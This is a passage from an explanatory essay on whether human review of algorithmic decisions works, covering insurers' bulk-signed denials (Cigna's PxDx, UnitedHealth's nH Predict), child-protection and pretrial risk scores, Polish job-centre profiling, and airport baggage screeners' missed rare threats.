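Bressman's objection is persuasive for the riskier drugs. Doctronic could have run its software in the background while doctors handled renewals, and collected thousands of comparisons without issuing a prescription. Utah could also drop the requirement for a doctor's approval one drug at a time, starting with drugs for which a mistaken 90-day renewal would do little harm, and keep it for blood thinners until far more than 250 patients had taken part.

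In November 2026 the state published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient. By that definition, Nolla's patients after the first hundred do not get a meaningful review. The draft would put systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review in a separate category, but would not ban them.

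## Health insurance denials signed in bulk

Many US states require one of a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Patients allege that UnitedHealth used a computer's estimate of how long they would need care in place of a doctor's decision.

### Cigna's PxDx

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, used internal records and interviews with former staff to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It deals with tests and treatments that patients have already had:

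1. Cigna lists the diagnoses that it accepts as reasons for a given test.
2. Software compares each claim's diagnosis code with the list.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a company doctor for denial.
4. The doctor signs a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.
5. Each patient gets a letter saying the test was not medically necessary. The denial stands unless the patient appeals.

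Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work. Three doctors signed at least 264,000 of the denials. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time. (Even the Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender reportedly took about 20 seconds.)

Extra time would have helped little unless the doctors also opened the files. A doctor who sees only two codes can confirm that they don't match, but can't tell whether the patient needed the test. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though one could hardly have been documented without a test. An outside reviewer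 overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said PxDx never denies anyone care, because the patient has already had the service. That is true of the test already done, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may well refuse a later test.

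Cigna built the system because proper reviews were expensive. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for an inexpensive test was often cheaper than denying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Proper reviews would have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if Cigna skipped them.

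Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, defends it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and says everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He may be right about many of the claims, but Cigna could not know which ones without opening the files.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare is the federal health programme for Americans over 65. More than half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover their care. The insurer therefore keeps more money when a member leaves a nursing facility sooner.

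UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages such stays. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose dates for reviewing the patient's progress. At each review, the coordinator can authorise a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director, a physician. Coordinators can't deny coverage, but medical directors can. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

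The health news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but a coordinator who let one patient stay longer would need another to leave early. The complaint, citing STAT, says the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

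The estimate could influence denials even if UnitedHealth's description is accurate. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days of care for a woman with a broken hip, and on day 17 she still can't climb stairs. Her coordinator can authorise another week and miss the target, or refer her case to a medical director. The estimate therefore helps determine which cases reach the director and when, even if the director never sees it.

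### What the court has and hasn't decided

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers decide coverage. The two remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, in which the company told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, but the patients say an algorithm made them.

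The judge also let the patients sue before they had finished Medicare's four levels of appeal. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals and paid the few claims that neared the final level, so that nobody could finish. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that UnitedHealth had done this.

In March, the same court's *Order* (2026) deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over records on its internal AI review board and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

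By September 2026 the two sides were preparing expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. An earlier timetable scheduled work with trial experts until April 2027, so a trial before then is unlikely. Humana, which also used naviHealth, and Cigna face similar lawsuits.

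The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) used company documents to show that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth was introducing several kinds of automation at the time, so the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

### What the 90% reversal rate measures

The "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It does not directly measure errors among denials that nobody appealed.

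Better figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. (Prior authorization means getting the insurer's agreement before treatment.) The 19 insurers covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). For every 10,000 requests, the insurers' rates work out as follows:

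- They denied 1,200.
- Patients or their providers appealed 216 of the denials.
- The insurers reversed 205 of those, or 95%.
- Nobody appealed the other 984.

If every reversal was right, at least 17% of the denials were wrong (205 of 1,200). If all the unappealed denials were wrong too, the share would be 99%. The true share could be almost anywhere between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even the 17% is uncertain, because KFF, a health research organisation, suggests that insurers may reverse denials to avoid a hearing before an independent reviewer. Losing there would hurt their plans' government quality ratings.

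For a 2022 report, the inspector general re-examined a random sample of denials from one week in 2019, appealed or not, and found that 13% of denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of care, so the rate for nursing facilities may be higher. But the finding shows that treating the reversal rate as an error rate is misleading.

In the June 2024 data, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. This is weaker evidence against nH Predict than it looks, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, and because the figures cover admissions, while much of the lawsuit concerns stays that ended too early. The reversals are better evidence of a problem with naviHealth's reviews, whether or not an algorithm was involved. An industry group told MedCity News (2026) that the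 data are out of date because insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. That change reduces the number of denials but doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones more accurate.

### The patient as reviewer

When a company doctor signs a denial without reviewing it, the patient who receives it is the first person to examine it properly. The table shows a hypothetical insurer that denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. In this example, wrongly denied patients appeal as often as other denied patients and always win.

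| Share who appeal | Source of the rate | Wrong denials corrected | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Insurers' denials in 2021, reported by PBS | 0.4 | 199.6 |
| 5% | Cigna's own estimate for PxDx | 10 | 190 |
| 12% | Medicare Advantage prior authorization in 2023 | 24 | 176 |
| 18% | Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 36 | 164 |

The lowest appeal rate, 0.2%, comes from federal data on more than 49 million denials, according to PBS. The lawsuit uses the same rate for UnitedHealth's patients, which is probably too low, since Potter gives 12% for Medicare Advantage as a whole. People with good cases probably appeal more often than the table assumes. But even if 36% of the wrongly denied patients appealed and won, 128 of the 200 errors would remain.

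The share of wrong denials that patients catch, *c*, is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal multiplied by their chance of winning. This is 5%, far below the 30% that the imaginary reviewer catches in the first example.

Patients and their doctors have information the insurer's software lacks and could be very good reviewers, but many patients are ill and few know the insurer's criteria. A Medicare Advantage patient whose nursing care is ending may get only two days' notice, and has to request a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage stops. Even with medical training, Van Terheyden needed two appeals to recover $350.

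The low rate of appeals also makes wrong denials profitable. If 5% of wrongly denied patients recover a $350 payment, the insurer keeps an average of $332.50 per wrong denial, before the cost of handling appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it made sense from a cost perspective to deny everything and see what came back.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that, in December 2022, a UnitedHealth working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Predicting successful appeals could help the company correct bad denials before sending them, but it is harder to defend predicting which patients would not appeal, unless the company only wanted to plan its staffing.

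### What the new laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software's output must not be based solely on data about groups of patients, and the state can inspect the software.

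Other states and the federal government have similar rules:

| Rule | Who decides a denial | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | A person | No automated system may make a denial, even partly |
| Nebraska LB 77 (in force 2026) | A person | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 (in force July 2026) | The insurer's medical director | Individual review and independent medical judgement |
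| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | The decision must reflect the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes |
| WISeR (from January 2026) | A licensed clinician | The decision must follow Medicare's coverage rules |

Maryland also passed a law in 2025 that resembles California's. These state laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays claims itself, and such plans cover most people insured through a job. Under the Minnesota court's reasoning, the laws would also not protect Medicare Advantage members such as Lokken, who depend on the federal rules. Under guidance from 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

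WISeR is a six-year federal pilot in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorization. In six states, technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can support an approval, but only a clinician can decide that a request fails the coverage rules. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for the quality of their work. They therefore earn more when their clinicians refuse more requests, although providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

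### Time, records and freedom to disagree

Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 denials in ten seconds. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said the company's lawyers had approved it. A rule that only requires review by a qualified person can therefore leave the decision unchanged. To make a difference, it must also ensure that the reviewer has the patient's records, enough time to read them and the freedom to disagree.

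The newer rules are strongest on the use of patient records. California's law requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who never opens the file cannot do, so PxDx as former staff described it would break that law. Nebraska's wording is weaker, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's click means the AI was not the sole basis for the denial.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. California sets deadlines for answering a request, which protect patients from delay but if anything push reviewers to hurry. An insurer could have software summarise each record, give the doctor 30 seconds to read the summary and say that the doctor had considered the patient's history, even though the doctor would have missed anything the summary left out.

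Arizona's law comes closest to protecting the medical director's freedom to disagree, because it bars the director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. But regulators cannot directly observe whether a doctor's judgement is independent. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a doctor who is legally free to disagree can still know that each disagreement will slow them down. A ban on paying doctors per denial would not prohibit scorecards that measure speed.

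Regulators could check all three conditions with information that insurers already have or could easily collect. Computer logs record whether a doctor opened a file and for how long, and contracts and scorecards list the targets. Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of denials. If the error rate is 13%, a sample of 250 would estimate it to within about four percentage points. The HHS Office of Inspector General has asked Medicare to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, but Medicare did not say whether it agreed.

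### Requiring a person only for denials

Most of these rules let software approve a request without a person. This is sensible because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, and the insurer has the data and the motive to look for it. A wrong denial leaves a patient without care or with a bill, and the patient may never challenge it. CVS, another large insurer, looked for wrong approvals without being legally required to. According to the Senate subcommittee, it tested a model built to maximise approvals, found that it approved too many requests, and tracked what it called "Mistake" approvals.

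Reviewing only denials also takes much less time. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 nursing facility requests would take 1,667 hours, compared with 200 hours for the 1,200 denials. Patients with straightforward requests would get an answer immediately.

The requirement may help patients even if the doctors catch few errors. If each denial needs a real review costing a few hundred dollars, an insurer gains nothing by refusing a test to save $135, so it will pay for the test. Some of those tests will be unnecessary, and everyone will pay for them through premiums. Wrong approvals can also harm patients directly, for instance when they lead to an unnecessary operation. For expensive or risky procedures, there is a good case for checking some approvals too.

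Automatic approval can also influence denials. If software approves the easy requests, doctors see only the rest and may assume that something is wrong with them. The subcommittee warned that reviewers could feel pressure to rubber-stamp even when insurers use software only to approve requests. When UnitedHealth tested an "Auto Authorization Model" in 2021, reviews became faster and denials increased. The company said the model found evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed, which may be true. An insurer could test this by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling the doctors which ones. If the doctors denied those at nearly the same rate as the others, the insurer could learn little from their denials about who needed care.

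## Risk scores for child-protection workers and judges

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, are better placed to disagree with a computer than Cigna's doctors, who denied claims without opening the patients' files. The staff hear the allegation against a family and can read its records themselves. The county began giving them risk scores in 2016, but a software fault made some of the scores wrong. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to bad advice about real cases.

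### From the call to the score

The county's hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires an investigation when somebody alleges physical or sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over most other reports, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to help with these:

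1. A call screener takes the report and enters the names of the children and adults involved.
2. Software looks them up in a database that links 21 sources, including child-protection records, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings.
3. A statistical model weighs more than 100 factors and scores each child from 1 to 20.
4. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the report and recommends whether to investigate.
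5. A supervisor decides.

The first version predicted whether a court would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. A foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag. A supervisor could still override the flag, although the department documents and reviews these overrides. Under the first version, supervisors ordered an investigation for 61% of flagged reports, 47% of other high-scoring ones and 31% of low-scoring ones.

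The department put the model's accuracy in predicting foster care at 70%. This means that when a child who later went into care is compared with one who did not, the first has the higher score 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so staff had good reason to disagree with the score fairly often.

A second version replaced the first in December 2018 and no longer predicted further reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the county still uses the tool and describes it as supporting professional judgement rather than replacing it.

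### When the displayed scores were wrong

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied 11,802 reports, from before and after the tool was introduced, where staff could choose whether to investigate. The fault had made some database searches return zero for families that had a relevant history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score staff saw with the corrected score, which the county calculated later. Most of the errors were small.

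| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" flag, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or should have been lower | About 30% |

Staff were good at avoiding omission errors. When a family should have had the flag, staff opened an investigation about as often whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The later findings of investigators, who could not see the score, suggest that these decisions were sound. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

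Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. If one flag in five was mistaken, they rejected about 32% of the correct ones, so *c* in the earlier calculation was larger than *f*, but not by much. The county reports that 47% of families with high scores but no flag were investigated, and staff investigated mistakenly flagged families more often than that. The flag may therefore have changed some decisions, although the two groups of families probably differed in other ways.

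A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score. The recalculated score was also a rough prediction, so a supervisor who rejected a correct flag did not necessarily make a mistake.

### What staff knew that the model did not

The screeners had spoken to the caller, and details of the allegation had long been a main influence on their decisions. The first version of the tool did not use those details, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), which describes the second version. Staff could also open the record system, where the family's history was still correct. They did not have to notice that a score was wrong, because a screener who heard an alarming account and then read about two earlier investigations would recommend a third whether the screen showed 12 or 19.

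The fault in Allegheny corrupted the model's inputs but, unlike the outdated entry at Minab, left the reviewers' evidence intact. If it had also corrupted the record system, staff would have had only the information from the call to rely on.

These workers, like most of the radiologists in the MASAI trial, had learned the job without the software, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff may not do as well. They are also unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or busy staff might have relied on it instead of opening the original records.

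Many screeners already distrusted the score. In a survey for the county, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, another 11% said they did so frequently, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk.

### Overrides and race

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced by itself. The county then told them that it used different data for its own analysis, so they repeated their calculations with those data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the new results:

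| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The "tool alone" is a policy of investigating every child with a high score, which the county never adopted. It would lead to many more investigations than staff carried out, which accounts for some of the gap. But if only children who qualify for the mandatory flag were investigated, there would be far fewer investigations and the gap would still be 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children). The main finding therefore also holds at this stricter threshold. In the first two rows, the gap is almost the same for staff with the tool as for staff without it. Staff using the tool prevented the disparity that automation would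 have added, but hardly reduced the existing one.

The new data also reversed Cheng and colleagues' finding that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff who used it. In the repeat analysis, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. Both analyses measured staff accuracy by how well staff predicted foster care and further reports, although staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in immediate danger.

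### The case against the tool and the county's reply

Critics object that the county's database mostly describes people who have used public services. It includes a poor parent's drug treatment in a public programme but not the treatment a wealthy parent pays for privately. According to the Associated Press, US Justice Department lawyers looked into whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer filed or assisted with complaints for three Allegheny families. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any finding.

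The county replies that the model does not use race, that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45% of families, and that staff can override the score. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, argues that workers should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. The county had no structured risk assessment before the tool, so the fair comparison is between the tool and hurried people searching a very large database.

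Critics also say that the model predicts what the child-protection system will do rather than whether someone will harm a child. The county answers that judges decide on foster care after hearing lawyers for every side. That only partly answers the criticism, because the county has usually investigated a case before it reaches a judge. Hospital records are better evidence against this criticism. Children with the highest foster-care score went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries about 21 times as often as those with the lowest, although these injuries were rare in both groups.

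A Stanford evaluation for Allegheny County found that staff investigated more high-risk children and fewer low-risk ones after the county introduced its screening tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. The county had also changed other policies in the meantime, and the later period included the first year of the pandemic.

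### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided these problems by running a randomised trial of a similar score in a Colorado county (n = 4,681). Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20.

When the score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports and did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from searching for the family's history, and that they spent more time on what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have produced worse results. They could not test this because legal and practical obstacles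 ruled out a group with no human decision.

The trial is the best evidence that such a score can help children when workers are free to disagree with it. Its evidence on race is weaker. The gaps in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but not by a statistically significant amount, and only 4% of the children were Black. (The Allegheny summary marks the narrowing of hospital disparities in Colorado as significant, apparently on the basis of an earlier version.)

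### Kentucky's judges

Judges use risk scores when they decide whether an arrested person can go home before trial. A 2011 Kentucky law made the scores a mandatory part of that decision. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people before trial, and over the following years they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for trends that differed by region.

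Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found a wider racial gap after the reform. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, she gave two explanations. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges generally overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson's regional adjustment would remove much of the first effect, which may be why the two studies disagree. The second effect is more worrying because the freedom to override let judges treat people with the same score differently.

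### The experiment in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA uses a person's age and nine factors from their criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail, which the person must pay to be released, or a signature bond, which is only a promise to return.

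*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had the police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. In early results covering 1,891 people, the judge ordered cash bail for about 25%, with or without the PSA.

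The recommendation did affect who had to pay. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail if the judge did not see it | Cash bail if the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was available. In the other cases, where it was hidden, the judge's decisions differed from it 30.1% of the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore brought only about one decision in 18 into line with it.

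It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements. If a person stays in jail because they can't pay cash bail, nobody learns whether they would have committed a crime after release on a signature bond. Randomisation helps because the two groups should contain equal shares of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group must be facing needless cash bail.

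Imai and colleagues found that 52.4% of people without a PSA received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% of those with one. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Showing the recommendation also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing when to reject it.

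Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white people. So the judge's departures from the PSA were useful on the whole, as the Allegheny workers' departures from their tool seem to have been. But the judge could do just as well without the PSA, so there was little reason to provide it.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. Imai and colleagues had earlier seen signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, which widened the gap between men and women.

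Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that the type of bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even perfect advice and overrides could hardly have reduced crime, though they could still have spared people needless time in jail.

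In a later trial in four Utah counties, judges decided from paper files alone. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that they saw the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history they looked up and, in some cases, the PSA. The paper notes that researchers could therefore see everything the judges saw, which was impossible in Dane County.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a profile. People in the third profile, rated hardest to place in work, were eligible for very little help. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

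The clerks' working conditions gave reason to suspect rubber-stamping, which a low override rate alone does not prove. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz wrote that clerks had little time for each person and that some feared trouble with their superiors if they changed a profile. Some reportedly adjusted the answers instead until the computer produced the profile they wanted. The official rate would not count these adjustments as overrides, so clerks may have disagreed with the computer more often than the rate suggests, but nobody could review those disagreements.

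Like Allegheny's screeners, a Polish clerk who had just interviewed someone could have information the software lacked, such as that the person was about to lose their childcare. But the clerks received a finished decision and had to justify changing it, whereas Allegheny's supervisors had a score to consider when they chose whether to investigate. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set the system's rules on personal data by regulation rather than by statute. The government ended it in 2019.

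### Green's burden of proof

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including Allegheny's. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public, which lets agencies adopt faulty tools and blame front-line staff for the results.

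Green would require an agency to show in writing, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, that it improves people's decisions, and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. Without the evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm, even if a person made the final decision.

Poland's system fits Green's criticism well. Allegheny's fits it only in part, because staff there corrected many wrong scores, most clearly those that were too low. They could do this because they had separate information, experience and real authority to disagree, so their success is no reason to expect the same from a clerk or doctor who lacks them. The county also gives the kind of reassurance that worries Green when it answers complaints of bias partly by pointing out that staff can override the score, since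 an override can help one family but does not change whose history the database contains.

Before introducing the tool, the county held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review, which would have met some of Green's requirements. But it had no evidence that staff could recognise a bad score until a later software failure provided it. The county had also decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. Green's rule would have to allow limited trials, since an agency can hardly prove that oversight works without trying it. Colorado's trial shows that this is feasible even when children's safety is at stake.

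Dane County did run a trial, but it began supplying the PSA in all eligible cases in January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). The final results came four years later and showed no benefit, yet the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as available to the court commissioners who set bail. The trial found no harm either, so keeping the PSA may take up little more than the clerks' time. Under Green's rule, however, the county would have to stop using it until someone showed that it improved decisions.

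## Airport baggage screening and ways to keep reviewers alert

Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Airports already run this kind of test on screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. Software inserts fake weapons into some of the images and records how many each screener finds.

### The screener's task

A screener has only seconds to decide whether a bag might contain a gun, a knife or a bomb, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Officers search suspicious bags by hand or test them for traces of explosive. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* explains that the X-ray machine shows metal in blue, organic material in orange and extremely dense objects in black. Most objects appear partly transparent, so a knife under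 a laptop blends into it.

Software can also search the image for threats. According to *Meta-Transfer Learning Driven Tensor-Shot Detector for the Autonomous Localization and Recognition*, many researchers want software to screen every bag and people to check its alarms. If the software missed a bomb, no person would then review the image of that bag.

### Why people miss rare threats

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

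In easy searches, people miss targets partly because they get used to pressing "no" and press it too soon. They catch many of these mistakes if they can go back and correct an answer. Chen and Howe note that allowing corrections does not help in harder searches.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained American airport screeners on five sets of bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected weapons better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

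*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a very large effect on how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, such as a gun in a bag (Hedges' *g* = 1.80), and no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects (*g* = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the first figure may be too high. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

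To see how a change of threshold works, let *c* and *f* now be the shares of threats and of harmless bags that a screener stops. The standard measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A screener who stops 90% of threats and 10% of harmless bags has a *d*′ of 2.56. So does one who stops 70% of threats and 2.1% of harmless bags. The second screener is just as able but wants more evidence. Suppose that 100 bags in 10,000 contain a threat:

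| Threshold | Threats missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Higher | 30 | 205 | 235 |

Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will choose the higher threshold and miss three times as many threats. That is a bad choice at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. Most laboratory studies used targets in 2% to 5% of images, but bombs are much rarer than that. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were extremely bad at detecting the rarest items.

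### Threat image projection

Airports in many countries have to use a system called threat image projection:

1. Software picks a stored X-ray of a weapon and merges it into the image of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener decides whether to stop the bag.
3. A message reveals the fake.
4. The software adds the result to the screener's record.

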